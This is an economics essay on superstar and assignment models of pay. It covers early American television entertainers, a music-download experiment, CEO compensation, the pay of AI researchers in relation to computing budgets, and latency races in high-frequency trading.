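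The model predicts that the best performers then gain the most, and those slightly below them gain much less. As the stars serve more people, the price of a unit of quality falls, so average performers should earn less or leave the occupation. Researchers can test these predictions without measuring talent.

Early American television suited such a test because it was local. In a 2021 version of the paper, Koenig explains that stations had to film live and near their antennas because they had no practical way to record shows and relayed pictures were poor. A new station gave entertainers in its city a much larger audience than entertainers elsewhere could reach. Successful performers had typically played to a few hundred people at a time, and television audiences were roughly ten times as large or more. An early draft of *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* put the increase for top entertainers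 at nearly threefold, so the size of the increase in audience is uncertain.

The government decided which places would get stations first, using fixed characteristics such as population. This made it less likely that stations appeared wherever the entertainment business was already growing. In 1948, the Federal Communications Commission discovered an error in the model it used to prevent interference between neighbouring signals, and it stopped issuing licences for four years. Some places that had been next in line therefore had to wait for reasons unrelated to their entertainers.

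Koenig used census records from 1940 to 1970 for actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets. He compared how their pay changed in places that gained a television station and in places that did not. A local station raised the share of entertainers whose pay was in the top 1 per cent nationally from about 4 per cent to about 8 per cent.

Just below that level, between the 95th and 99th percentiles of American pay, the number of entertainers rose by about half, but the margin of error included no change. The increase between the 90th and 95th percentiles was smaller still. The number of entertainers fell at every pay level from the 25th to the 90th percentile and rose among the lowest paid.

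Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13 per cent wherever people could receive a signal, including many places without their own station. This estimate is much less precise than the result for the top 1 per cent, and the true loss could plausibly have been from about 1 per cent to more than 20 per cent.

Several checks suggest that television caused these changes. The number of highly paid entertainers did not rise in places where the Commission had delayed licences. In places that did get stations, the number of highly paid doctors, engineers and managers did not rise. Entertainers moving to cities with stations could account for at most a quarter of the effect.

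The effect also disappeared after the videotape recorder arrived in 1956 and production moved to national centres. Koenig describes Korla Pandit, an organist who became famous in Los Angeles for playing exotic music in a jewelled turban on a local station. Readers of a local television magazine voted him the personality who most deserved national recognition, but he never achieved it. By the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at shopping mall openings.

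The census did not record exact pay at the very top, so the study shows how many entertainers reached the top 1 per cent but not how much the most famous of them earned. It also does not measure how talented the winners were. Koenig traced people listed as television stars in 1950 back to the 1940 census and found that roughly 60 per cent of them had already been in the top tenth of earners. Television mostly gave a larger audience to people who were already successful, whether through talent or fame.

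Koenig doesn't expect the same result everywhere, since superstar effects arise only where one person's talent cannot easily replace another's.

### Stars who are no better than their rivals

Adler has argued since 1985 that stars can emerge even among equally talented artists. He reasons that people enjoy music or theatre more as they learn more about it, which they do by listening, talking to friends, and reading newspapers and magazines. Friends and articles that discuss an artist are easier to find when she is popular, so people prefer artists whom others already follow.

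Suppose many artists are equally good and people at first choose among them at random. By chance, one artist gets slightly more followers than the rest. This makes her more attractive to the next person, who adds to her lead. This process, in which early success causes later success whatever the quality of the work, is called cumulative advantage.

Luck alone can give one of two equally good singers most of the fans. Suppose each starts with one fan, and every newcomer chooses between them with probability proportional to each singer's current number of fans. The singer who attracts the first newcomer has two fans to her rival's one, and a 75 per cent chance of leading after a very large number of choices. Across all such markets, every division of the fans is by then equally likely, so the leader has at least three-quarters of the fans in half of the markets and at least 95 per cent in one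 in ten.

Adler's theory also explains how a star can stay rich when others are just as good. A rival cannot win the star's audience by offering the same music for less, because listeners would lose the benefit of following the same artist as everybody else. Borghans and Groot had suggested that audiences stay loyal because they want to see the performer who is known to be the best. Adler replies that a low enough price should compensate audiences for slightly less talent, so Borghans and Groot's explanation works only if "the best" means the most popular.

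Borghans and Groot also objected that if anyone could become the star, the candidates would spend so much on promotion that the winner would have little left. Adler answers that each candidate will spend no more than her chance of winning is worth. With 100 equal candidates and a prize of $1 million, that is at most $10,000 each, so the winner keeps at least $990,000. Together, though, the candidates may spend as much as the prize is worth, which is the kind of waste that Frank and Cook describe. Rosen thought that Frank and Cook exaggerated the problem, because people who enter sport and the arts soon discover their chances and leave if those are poor.

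Adler's star is no better than many artists who would have taken her place for much less money. Most of her income is therefore rent, meaning earnings above what was needed to bring her into the market. An equally good artist can easily seem worse to audiences, who know the star's work well and her rivals' work hardly at all. In Adler's view, success makes some artists appear more talented than others, and this apparent difference then seems to justify their success.

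In other economists' explanations, talent matters but is hard to recognise. In Glenn MacDonald's 1988 model, which Adler summarises, artists differ in how often they perform well. Many newcomers try, and those who perform badly drop out. Audiences pay more to see artists with a good record because those artists are more likely to perform well.

Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and mediocrities*, argues that markets may discover too few talented people. Employers keep hiring workers known to be mediocre, when they could try out novices who are probably worse but might turn out to be much better. People with proven talent are therefore scarcer than they need to be, and their pay is higher. On this account, the stars are better than the people they compete with, but others who might have been as good never got the chance to show it. The problem is worst where nobody can judge a beginner's talent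 without an expensive trial, as when a studio has to make a whole film to find out whether an actor can succeed in a leading role.

### Eight copies of one music market

In real life each song is released only once, so nobody can see how it would have done with different luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this problem by running the same market several times. They set up a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free.

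The researchers ran two successive experiments. In each, they randomly assigned people to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs, or to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts began at zero. Each world had about 700 participants and the independent group about 1,400, according to the supplement by Salganik and colleagues.

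Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. This share reflects how much these particular listeners liked the song without influence from others, and it does not depend on expert opinion. They measured success by the song's share of downloads in each world.

In the first experiment the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much more obvious.

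In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The same song also did better in some worlds than in others. To check that this was more than chance, the researchers repeatedly split the independent group into random halves, each about the size of one world. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two such halves, and the difference was statistically significant in both experiments. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment, where it was obvious which songs were popular.

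Better songs were still more successful on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. The market share of the best songs varied most from world to world, because a good song that also had early luck could become a huge hit. Songs in the middle changed rank the most.

In the second experiment, average success rose more steeply towards the top of the quality range than in the first. The researchers concluded that at least some of the convexity between quality and success comes from social influence. An economist who looked at a single market might attribute all of the convexity to Rosen's two ingredients.

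Most participants listened to only one song and downloaded none. In the second experiment, a typical song had only about 21 downloads in each world, so a few early visitors could have made a large difference. Salganik and colleagues suspect that influence is stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it and people can discuss what they like.

The comparison between the two experiments is also harder to interpret than the comparisons within each. Women made up 36 per cent of participants in the first and 74 per cent in the second because the researchers recruited from different parts of the same site, though they doubted that the difference had much effect. In the second experiment, the popular songs were the easiest to find, and people may have clicked on the first song in the list simply because it was first.

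This evidence only partly supports Adler's theory. The experiment confirms that popular songs attract more listeners because they are popular, but participants could not discuss the songs on the site. They may have used the download counts to judge which unknown songs were worth their time, rather than which songs other people would want to talk about. Since the songs were free, the experiment also could not test whether a popular artist can keep her audience when an equally good one charges less.

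### What a better performance is worth

Evidence from real markets is also inconclusive. Adler reviews a study by William Hamlen, who measured the harmonic quality of singers' voices and compared it with their record sales. Singers with better voices sold more, but sales differed much less than voice quality did, which is the opposite of what Rosen's theory predicts. Günther Schulze objected that harmonic quality may not be what makes a good rock or folk singer.

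Lucifora and Simmons found that pay in Italian football was more unequal than talent. They attributed this to spectators preferring famous players to equally good but less familiar ones. Kee Chung and Raymond Cox showed that sales of music records follow the pattern expected if each sale made the next more likely. Schulze replied that buyers who chose purely on talent could produce the same pattern.

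The two explanations have different consequences for someone deciding whether to improve. In this version of the earlier example, the two singers still start with one fan each, but one is 5 per cent better. In one market, newcomers judge for themselves, and the better singer's chance of winning each of them is 5 per cent higher than her rival's. In the other, newcomers also follow the crowd, so each singer's chance depends on her quality multiplied by her number of fans. The table gives approximate results after a million choices.

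| | Newcomers judge for themselves | Newcomers also follow the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the better singer leads | almost 100% | 66% |
| Better singer's average share of fans | 51% | 61% |
| Average gap between leader and follower | 2 points | 53 points |

When people follow the crowd, the leader is usually far ahead, but a third of the time the leader is the weaker singer. Being 5 per cent better is worth only 22 points on average, about two-fifths of the 53-point gap between the singers. The rest of the gap is due to luck, so anyone who saw only the final numbers might overestimate the reward for being better.

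Those 22 points are still about nine times what the same advantage brings when newcomers judge for themselves. Copying other people's choices makes success less predictable, but on average it also magnifies small differences in quality, as it seems to have done in the second music experiment. So a performer who treats the sales at each chart position as the reward for reaching that rank in skill will overestimate what extra skill would earn her, though it may still earn her more than it would if buyers ignored each other's choices.

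A small early lead can matter more than a small difference in quality. If the two singers were equally good but one began with two fans instead of one, she would end up ahead 75 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the singer who was 5 per cent better. Adler mentions authors who buy copies of their own books to get onto the bestseller list, and musicians who pay disc jockeys to play their records.

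Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found evidence of such an effect in the Queen Elizabeth Competition for pianists, where the organisers draw lots to decide who plays when. The order affected how highly the judges placed the pianists, although it had nothing to do with how well they could play. Those who placed highly went on to have more successful careers.

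## Chief executives, AI researchers and the size of what they run

A recording lets one singer serve millions of listeners, but a chief executive can run only one company at a time, and each company has only one chief executive. Companies vary greatly in size. A decision that raises a firm's value by 1 per cent adds far more money at a large firm than at a small one, so large firms can afford to pay more for the same ability. In an assignment model, competition among firms for executives sends the most able people to the largest firms and determines what they earn.

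### Four firms and four executives

Suppose four firms are worth $10, $20, $40 and $80 billion, and the abilities of four executives differ in equal steps. Each step up in ability adds 0.01 per cent to the value of whichever firm the executive runs. One step is therefore worth $1 million at the smallest firm, $2 million at the second, $4 million at the third and $8 million at the largest.

The firms' combined value is highest when the best executive runs the largest firm. If the two best executives swapped jobs, the largest firm would lose $8 million and the second largest would gain only $4 million.

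This arrangement lasts only if each executive earns enough that the next smaller firm has nothing to gain by hiring her away. The $10 billion firm would gain $1 million by replacing its executive with the next better one, so the better one must earn at least $1 million more. Likewise, the $20 billion firm would pay up to $2 million more for the next better executive than for its own, and the $40 billion firm up to $4 million more. The table shows the lowest pay that keeps everyone in place if the least able executive earns $1 million.

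| Value of firm | Executive's ability, compared with the least able | Step in pay from the executive below | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | – | – | $1 million |
| $20 billion | +0.01% | $1 million | $2 million |
| $40 billion | +0.02% | $2 million | $4 million |
| $80 billion | +0.03% | $4 million | $8 million |

Talent rises in equal steps, but each step adds twice as much pay as the one before. The best executive earns eight times as much as the least able, although choosing her instead would raise any given firm's value by only 0.03 per cent. If all four firms were worth $10 billion, each step would add $1 million in pay and she would earn $4 million, so half her pay comes from differences in firm size.

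Her pay also depends on the size of firms she does not run. If the largest firm doubled in size, the lowest pay that would keep her there would still be $8 million, because no rival would bid more for her. If the smallest firm grew to $15 billion, it would bid $1.5 million more for the next executive up than for its own, instead of $1 million more, and all three executives above the lowest would earn an extra $500,000.

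The largest firm gains $8 million from having the best executive instead of the second best, but pays her only $4 million more. With just four firms, she could bargain for some of the other $4 million. Autor explains that in Terviö's version of the model, firm size and ability both vary continuously, so there is always a rival firm almost as large as hers and nothing is left to bargain over.

### The pay equation

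Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, turned this reasoning into a formula that they could compare with data. They rank firms by size and executives by ability, with number 1 at the top, so that executive n runs firm n. S(n) is the value of the firm, T(n) the executive's ability and w(n) her pay. The extra pay for a slightly abler executive must equal the extra value she would bring:

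w′(n) = C · S(n)^γ · T′(n).

C measures how strongly ability affects a firm's value, and γ measures how that effect grows with the firm's size. When γ is 1, as in the four-firm example, a given executive would raise any firm's value by the same percentage.

To get from these steps to the level of pay, one has to know how firm sizes and abilities are spaced. Gabaix and Landier assume that size falls with rank as n^(−α). When α is 1, the second largest firm is half the size of the largest and the tenth is a tenth of it, a pattern called Zipf's law. For ability they rely on extreme value theory, the mathematics of the highest values in a large sample. It implies that for almost any standard distribution, the gaps between neighbours near the top are roughly proportional to n^(β−1), where β depends on the distribution. Adding up all the steps in pay from the bottom then gives

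w(n) = D · S(n\*)^(β/α) · S(n)^(γ − β/α).

Here n\* is a reference firm, which Gabaix and Landier take to be the 250th largest, and D is the same for every firm. From data on American companies they estimate that α and γ are both about 1 and β about 2/3, so that pay is proportional to

S(n\*)^(2/3) · S(n)^(1/3).

In any one year, a firm eight times as large as another therefore pays its chief executive twice as much. But if every firm grows eightfold, pay also rises eightfold, because all the rival bids have grown.

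Gabaix and Landier checked both parts of the formula against the pay of chief executives at the 1,000 largest American firms between 1992 and 2004. Their basic estimates of the two exponents were 0.37 for the executive's own firm and 0.72 for the reference firm, close to one third and two thirds. The match looks even better over a longer period. From 1980 to 2003, the average value of the 500 largest firms and chief executives' pay both rose sixfold after inflation.

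### A gap of 0.016 per cent

Gabaix and Landier also used the formula to calculate how much abler the best executives are. The 250th largest firm was worth $25.0 billion in 2003. They found that if it could replace its chief executive for a year with the best one in the economy, at no extra cost, its value would rise by 0.016 per cent, or about $4 million. Under the same assumptions, the best executive earns 530 per cent more than the 250th. Median pay among the 500 best-paid chief executives was $8.34 million in 2004, so the best would earn about $53 million.

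The next table applies their figures to some of the ranks in between.

| Rank | Value of firm | Value the executive would add to a given firm, compared with the 250th | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | $25 billion | – | $8.3 million |
| 100 | $62.5 billion | 0.008% | $11.3 million |
| 50 | $125 billion | 0.011% | $14.3 million |
| 10 | $625 billion | 0.015% | $24.4 million |

Pay is strongly convex in ability, measured as the percentage that an executive adds to a firm's value. Between the 250th and the 100th rank, ability rises by almost 0.008 percentage points and pay by $3 million. Between the 50th and the 10th, ability rises by only half as much, but pay rises by $10 million. The estimate of β implies that the best executives are already close to a ceiling on ability, but pay has no ceiling because it keeps rising with firm size.

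The figure of 530 per cent depends on Zipf's law holding exactly, even for the largest firms. The largest firm would then have been worth 250 times as much as the 250th, or $6.25 trillion, and no company in 2004 was worth close to that. In the table, the tenth executive earns about 190 per cent more than the 250th.

The finding that the gap in ability is small depends much less on the formula. Gabaix and Landier point out that a firm worth $25 billion could hire a better chief executive by paying, say, $25 million more. The firm would gain if she raised its value by more than 0.1 per cent. Since it does not hire her, its directors must expect her to add less than that.

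Terviö (2008), in *The Difference That CEOs Make*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming a formula for the spacing of talent. He worked backwards from executives' pay and firms' market values. If an executive at a $20 billion firm earns $2 million less than the executive just above him, the difference in their ability must be worth about 0.01 per cent of the firm's value. Market values need some adjustment first, because they include assets that a firm could sell to another firm and the expected effects of future chief executives. Terviö found that differences in pay were mostly due to differences between firms, and that the implied differences in ability mattered little to shareholders.

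A small percentage of a large company's value is a large sum. In slides for an earlier version, *Difference That CEOs Make* (2007), Terviö estimated that scarce ability at the 1,000 largest American firms was worth $21–25 billion in 2004. Gabaix and Landier report similar estimates from his 2003 draft, which used figures for 1999. In that draft's estimates, if every chief executive had been only as able as the 1,000th, the firms and their executives would together have lost $25–37 billion. All the executives together earned $5 billion, so shareholders received most of the benefit. Shareholders also receive most of the benefit in the four-firm example, where the three better executives add $34 million more than the least able one would in their places, and together earn $11 million more.

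### Ability that nobody has measured

Both calculations use pay as their only measure of ability. Suppose the four executives in the first example are equally able, and boards simply follow a custom of paying $1, $2, $4 and $8 million depending on the size of the firm. An economist who applied the model to these figures would still conclude that the executives differ in ability by steps of exactly 0.01 per cent. The model therefore shows that small differences in talent could produce the observed pay, but not that they do.

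The figure of 0.016 per cent could also be too low. Gabaix and Landier define talent as the market's estimate of an executive's ability, based on imperfect signals such as past results. Boards that cannot tell who is better will not pay much more for one candidate than another, so true differences in ability are surely larger. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, whose work they cite, found large differences in the quality of management among medium-sized firms. Other studies they mention found that firms did worse under a child of the founder than under a chief executive chosen in open competition.

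Research on how executives spend their time casts doubt on a different assumption, that ability can be measured on a single agreed scale. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020) distinguished "leaders", who spend their time in high-level meetings that cover several functions, from "managers", who mostly hold individual meetings about core functions. Firms that hired leaders did better, though the difference took three years to appear. But the paper estimated that the productivity gap arose because some firms had the wrong type of chief executive, not because leaders were better everywhere. If so, part of what looks like talent is a good fit between a person and a firm, which a single ranking of executives will miss.

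The best-paid chief executives are not necessarily the most able. In *Risk and the CEO Market*, Edmans and Gabaix conclude from a model that firms where the job is riskier or more unpleasant choose less talented chief executives and pay them more. Judging ability by pay alone would therefore overrate these executives.

Matveyev, in *Assortative Matching in Managerial Labor Markets*, estimated that firms with better executive teams outgrew their competitors by 30 per cent over five years. The estimate is hard to compare with 0.016 per cent because it covers whole teams and several years of growth. It also comes from a model of how executives and firms match, so it is not an independent measurement of ability either.

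### Pay that executives set for themselves

Assignment models assume that boards bargain hard on behalf of shareholders. Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried, two law professors, dispute this. *Is US CEO Compensation Inefficient*, by Core, Guay and Thomas, summarises their argument that chief executives largely control nominations to the board, so directors feel obliged to them and do little to hold down their pay. In their account, only the fear of outrage limits what chief executives take, and high pay is a rent from power over the board that need not reflect even a small advantage in ability.

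Bebchuk and Fried (2003), in *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem*, support this view with practices that are otherwise hard to explain. Companies have lent money to executives, made payments to those leaving, and provided generous retirement benefits that shareholders could not easily see. In the four-firm example, companies would have no reason to hide pay, because each executive earns only what a rival firm would have offered her.

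Gabaix and Landier answer that if executives' power explained the whole rise in pay since 1980, the average chief executive would have to be improperly taking about 80 per cent of her pay from shareholders, which they find implausible. They also compared firms using an index of how well each company's rules protect shareholders, and found that a firm scoring two standard deviations worse than another paid its chief executive about 11 per cent more. The index is crude, and the true effect may be larger, but 11 per cent is small compared with the 500 per cent rise in pay.

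Gabaix and Landier's model shows why comparing firms could miss most of the effect. If one firm in ten wants to pay its chief executive twice as much as other firms of its size, it has to value talent as though it were about eleven times its actual size, because pay rises only with the cube root of size. These firms' bids push up the price of able executives for everybody, and Gabaix and Landier calculate that the pay of all chief executives doubles. If one firm in ten wants to pay half as much, overall pay falls by only 9 per cent. A few weak boards could therefore raise pay at well-governed firms too, and a study comparing the two groups would find only a small difference. Gabaix and Landier accept that such contagion may account for part of the rise in pay, and say that nobody has yet measured it.

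Another explanation is that large firms are harder to monitor, so they must pay more to keep their executives' interests in line with the shareholders'. Autor notes that a chief executive's wealth should then be more closely tied to company value at larger firms, but it is less closely tied. According to estimates he reproduces, the chief executive of a company eight times the size of another gains only about a quarter as much from each extra dollar of company value.

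Economists have not settled how much of executive pay is due to competition for talent. In *Executive Compensation*, Edmans and Gabaix (2015) write that common pay practices looked like rent extraction because older theories of efficient contracts could not explain them. They argue that newer theories can, so the practices might be efficient, but they also point to some that appear inefficient. A later survey by Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter, also titled *Executive Compensation*, treats competition, executives' power, and institutional factors such as tax and accounting rules as explanations that can all be partly true.

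### Thirty years without a rise

The decades after the Second World War are the hardest test of the model. Frydman and Saks (2010), in *Executive Compensation*, collected company reports by hand to find what American executives had earned since 1936. Their sample covers the three best-paid officers at each of 101 companies that were among the 50 largest in 1940, 1960 or 1990. Median pay, adjusted for inflation, fell from about $0.9 million to $0.75 million in the first fifteen years. It then stayed almost flat until the mid-1970s, although companies grew considerably. Pay and company size grew at nearly the same rate only from 1980 to 2005.

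In the four-firm example, doubling the size of every firm doubles every step in pay. For about thirty years, actual pay did not grow with firm size in anything like this way. Frydman and Saks add that the close relationship between pay and firm size since then may be a coincidence, because any two things that both rise steadily will appear to be connected.

An earlier version of their work, Frydman and Saks (2007), found that the relationship between size and pay among firms in the same year had hardly changed, with larger companies paying more throughout. The theory was wrong about how other firms' growth affects an executive's pay. That effect occurs only if companies try to hire one another's executives.

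Gabaix and Landier suggest that their model may not fit American pay before 1970 because companies may then have trained their own chief executives and seldom hired them from elsewhere, as Japanese companies still did much later. They mention that Japanese chief executives earned about a third as much as Americans at firms of the same size, and that Japanese pay did not keep up when company values soared in the 1980s. Other possible explanations they list include a growing supply of capable managers and social norms against high pay.

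Ferreira and Nikolowa built a model in which the same market can settle into either of two states. In what they call the old economy, executives do not move between firms, inequality among them is low, and pay depends only weakly on firm size. In the new economy, executives move often and pay depends strongly on size. The model fits the decades of flat pay well, but it fits less well with the finding that larger firms already paid more in those decades, by about the same proportion as today.

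The period is also hard to explain with Bebchuk and Fried's theory. Frydman and Saks see no sign that boards supervised executives more strictly from the 1950s to the 1970s, yet pay was lower and companies granted fewer stock options. They doubt that any single theory can explain all seventy years.

Comparisons between countries give the model partial support. Using a survey of 17 countries, Gabaix and Landier found that chief executives of companies with similar sales earned more where the country's largest firms were bigger. The size of those largest firms accounted for about half of the variation in pay. But pay rose with their size to the power of 0.38, well below the two thirds the model predicts. Gabaix and Landier warn that the survey, which came from a consulting company, was lower in quality than most academic data.

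### Researchers and computing budgets

Since 2025, AI companies have made very large offers to a small number of researchers. An assignment model could explain these offers even if the researchers are not vastly better than their colleagues. Developing a leading AI model takes enormous computing power, and the people in charge decide which experiments to run with it. A slightly better choice of experiments is worth more when the computing budget is larger.

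Suppose four research leaders run computing budgets of $1, $2, $4 and $8 billion a year, and each step up in ability makes the computing 1 per cent more productive. To keep them in place, pay must rise by at least $10, $20 and $40 million a year at successive steps, so the best earns at least $70 million more than the least able. These figures are invented, but they show why researchers could earn more than the chief executives of much larger firms. Although the budgets are a tenth the size of the firms in the first example, a researcher who works directly on how the computing is used might plausibly improve it by 1 per cent, while a chief executive's advantage was only 0.01 per cent.

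The comparison between chief executives and AI researchers depends on what counts as size. In Terviö's model, a firm's size includes only what it cannot transfer to another firm, such as a well-known brand or its place in the market. Anything it could rent or sell should earn the ordinary market return and add nothing to the executive's pay. Much computing power can be rented or sold, and a company that can rent more next month has little reason to pay a premium for someone to manage what it already has. The comparison works better while chips and data centres are scarce, because rivals cannot quickly buy what a company has already secured.

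A company can also move computing power from one researcher to another, which it cannot do with whole firms. Gabaix and Landier contrast their own model with one by the economist Robert Lucas, in which an able manager attracts more capital. Suppose a researcher of ability T who uses an amount K of computing produces T · K^a, where a is below 1 because extra computing helps less and less. If each researcher receives computing until the last unit only just pays for itself, both her budget and the surplus she generates are proportional to

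T^(1/(1−a)).

A researcher who is 10 per cent better generates 21 per cent more when a is 0.5, and about 2.6 times as much when a is 0.9. The reward for talent then depends on how quickly extra computing stops being useful, much as a performer's reward in Rosen's model depends on how quickly it becomes harder to serve a larger audience. In this case a large budget results from the researcher's ability, and pay should rise in proportion to the budget instead of with its cube root.

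A research laboratory also differs from a company in having many researchers whose work affects the same computing budget. Gabaix and Landier extend their model to several executives at one firm, each with a separate effect on its value. By their estimates, someone whose job has an eighth of the effect of another job earns half as much. This would allow a laboratory to pay high salaries to people well below the top. But Gabaix and Landier assume that individual contributions add up, whereas researchers build on one another's ideas. A good idea can also reach a competitor when somebody changes jobs or publishes a paper, and the company that paid for it then gets only part of the benefit.

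New bidders can raise pay even when nobody becomes more able. Gabaix and Landier consider the case of fund managers who begin to hire from the same pool of talent as ordinary companies. If the new sector is as large as the old one, the pay of any given executive doubles. A firm that refuses to match the increase and accepts someone less able still pays about 59 per cent more than before. A technology company that decides to build its own leading AI model would affect researchers' pay in the same way. The effect depends on how much bidders believe talent matters, even if they are wrong, so a few companies with exaggerated hopes could raise pay at all the others.

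An offer is also weaker evidence than a salary. The total may cover several years, include shares that could lose their value, or depend on the researcher staying. A company may make an offer to deprive a competitor of someone important or to learn how the competitor works, and in either case the amount is a poor measure of how good the researcher is.

Gabaix and Landier suggest extending their method to other markets, including those for programmers, lawyers and surgeons. Testing it on AI researchers would require records of what they were actually paid, how much computing each directed, and how good their work had been before the offer. If the assignment model is right, equally able researchers should earn more at laboratories with larger budgets, and their pay should also rise when only rival laboratories grow. Data on movement between laboratories would matter too, given what happened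 to executives' pay in the decades when companies seldom hired from one another.

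## Speed races in high-frequency trading

Economists can measure a trading firm's speed in microseconds, or millionths of a second, whereas they have no natural unit for the ability of an executive or a researcher. High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell within microseconds. In one part of their business, the first firm to reach an exchange takes the whole profit, even if it is only a few microseconds ahead of the next.

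### One race, step by step

Suppose a share trades on two exchanges. On each, a market maker, a firm that makes money by standing ready to buy and sell, offers 100 shares at £10.01. Good news arrives, traders on the first exchange buy everything on offer, and the price there rises to about £10.03. For a moment, the offer at £10.01 remains on the second exchange. Traders call it a stale quote because its price no longer reflects public information.

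Several trading firms use computers to monitor the first exchange. Each firm sends the second exchange an order to buy at £10.01, usually with an instruction to cancel it if it cannot trade at once. The market maker's computer detects the same price change and sends a message withdrawing the offer. The second exchange processes these messages one at a time, in order of arrival.

If a buyer's message arrives first, that firm pays £10.01 for shares worth £10.03 and gains £2 at the market maker's expense. The other buyers receive notices that their orders have expired, and the market maker learns that it was too late to cancel. If the cancellation arrives first, the market maker avoids the loss and none of the buyers gets the shares.

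Traders call this sniping or latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a message arrives. It differs from trading on a better forecast because the winner knows nothing that its rivals don't. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the rules of the exchange. Even if all firms had identical equipment and saw the news at the same instant, the exchange would process one message first, and its sender would take the whole profit.

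### Records of failed messages

Ordinary market data show who traded on a stale quote but not who else tried. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses an exchange's full message traffic, which includes the notices sent to traders who were too late. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requested the records from the London Stock Exchange. They contain 2.2 billion messages about the shares of the country's 350 largest listed companies, over 43 trading days from August to October 2015.

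Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together, usually within about 200 microseconds, that the second participant could not have been reacting to the first. In the shares of a typical company among the largest 100, two relevant messages would arrive that close together by chance only once or twice a day. The researchers found 537 races a day for such a company, or about one a minute, and an average of 70 a day for the next 250 companies.

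The winner's most common margin over the runner-up was 5 to 10 microseconds, less than a ten-thousandth of the time it takes to blink. The median margin was 46 microseconds and the average 79. In about 4 per cent of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but random delays inside the exchange's computers put the winner's ahead. A day's races in a typical large company's shares lasted 0.043 seconds in total, yet races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading in the largest companies' shares, by value.

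The average race was worth about half a tick, or roughly £2. A tick is the smallest step by which a price can change. One race in ten was worth more than about £7. One second after the race, the winner was showing a loss in 22 per cent of races, because the price had not moved far enough to cover the cost of the trade or had moved back.

With some 71,000 races a day, these small sums add up to about £60 million a year for all trading in British shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races on the world's stock exchanges are worth about $5 billion a year. Their estimates for 2018 range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending mainly on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. They applied London's rate of profit to other countries' trading volumes without adjusting for differences between markets. The estimates also exclude bonds, currencies and futures, so the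 true total could lie well outside that range.

Six firms won 82 per cent of the races in large companies' shares. The same six lost about 85 per cent of them, counting the loser as the firm whose message was the first to fail. The most successful firm won 21 per cent of races and lost 18 per cent, while the second won 18 per cent and lost 27 per cent. A firm needs to be among the fastest to win often, but no firm in this group wins most of the races.

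Much of the money came from slower firms. Those outside the top six supplied 58 per cent, by value, of the quotes that race winners took. They tried to withdraw their stale quotes in only about 8 per cent of races, compared with 35 per cent for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that a slower firm hears that its quote has been taken before it works out that the quote is stale.

### Shorter opportunities, the same prize

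Budish and colleagues had earlier studied one type of trading opportunity over several years. A futures contract in Chicago and a fund whose shares trade in New York both track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Whenever one price moves before the other, a fast trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011.

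Budish and colleagues valued this one trade at about $75 million a year. Competition made traders much faster over those years, but the profit from a typical opportunity hardly changed, and the number of opportunities depended mostly on how much the market was moving. In the London data, too, the total at stake each day closely followed trading volume.

Speed of this kind is expensive. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) describes a privately built $300 million cable project from 2010 that cut a message's round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13. Firms have since moved to microwave links, specialised hardware and space beside the exchanges' computers, and in 2021 there were reports of dedicated satellite links between continents.

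The first firm to use a faster connection can win nearly every race that depends on it, but only until its main rivals have the connection too. The public gains little, since the only benefit is that prices in the two cities align a few milliseconds sooner.

### How decisive is a contest?

Economists often describe such rivalry with a contest function, which gives a contestant's chance of winning for any amount it spends. Gordon Tullock made a simple version well known in 1980 through his work on lobbying. If a firm spends x and its only rival spends 1, its chance of winning is

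p = x^r / (x^r + 1).

The exponent r measures decisiveness, so a higher r means the outcome depends less on chance. Lazear and Rosen's win curve shows how the probability of winning depends on the gap in skill, while the table shows how it depends on spending.

| r | Firm spends half as much as its rival | 10% less | 10% more | Twice as much | Returns to spending rise until its chance reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
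| 1 | 33% | 47% | 52% | 67% | they never rise |
| 2 | 20% | 45% | 55% | 80% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 26% | 72% | 99.9% | 45% |
| 100 | about 0% | 0.003% | 99.99% | about 100% | 49.5% |

The last column follows from the slope of the function. A little more spending raises the chance of winning by

dp/dx = r · p(1 − p) / x

per unit. The slope itself changes at the rate

d²p/dx² = r · p(1 − p) · [r(1 − 2p) − 1] / x².

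Everything outside the square brackets is positive, so returns rise only while r(1 − 2p) is greater than 1. Rearranged, the condition is

p < (r − 1) / (2r).

When r is 1 or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so each further pound adds less than the one before. When r is larger, each further pound adds more than the one before while the firm is well behind, but starts to add less before the firm draws level. Additional rivals replace the 1 in the denominator with a larger number and leave the condition unchanged. A firm that wins one race in six therefore still has rising returns if r is above 1.5.

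Here too, returns to skill can rise while returns to spending fall. Suppose r is 1 and each doubling of a firm's budget makes it one step faster. Increasing its budget from a quarter of its rival's to half raises its chance of winning from 20 to 33 per cent, and matching the rival's budget raises it to 50 per cent. The second step adds 17 percentage points, compared with 13 for the first, but it costs twice as much, so each extra pound adds less to the chance of winning.

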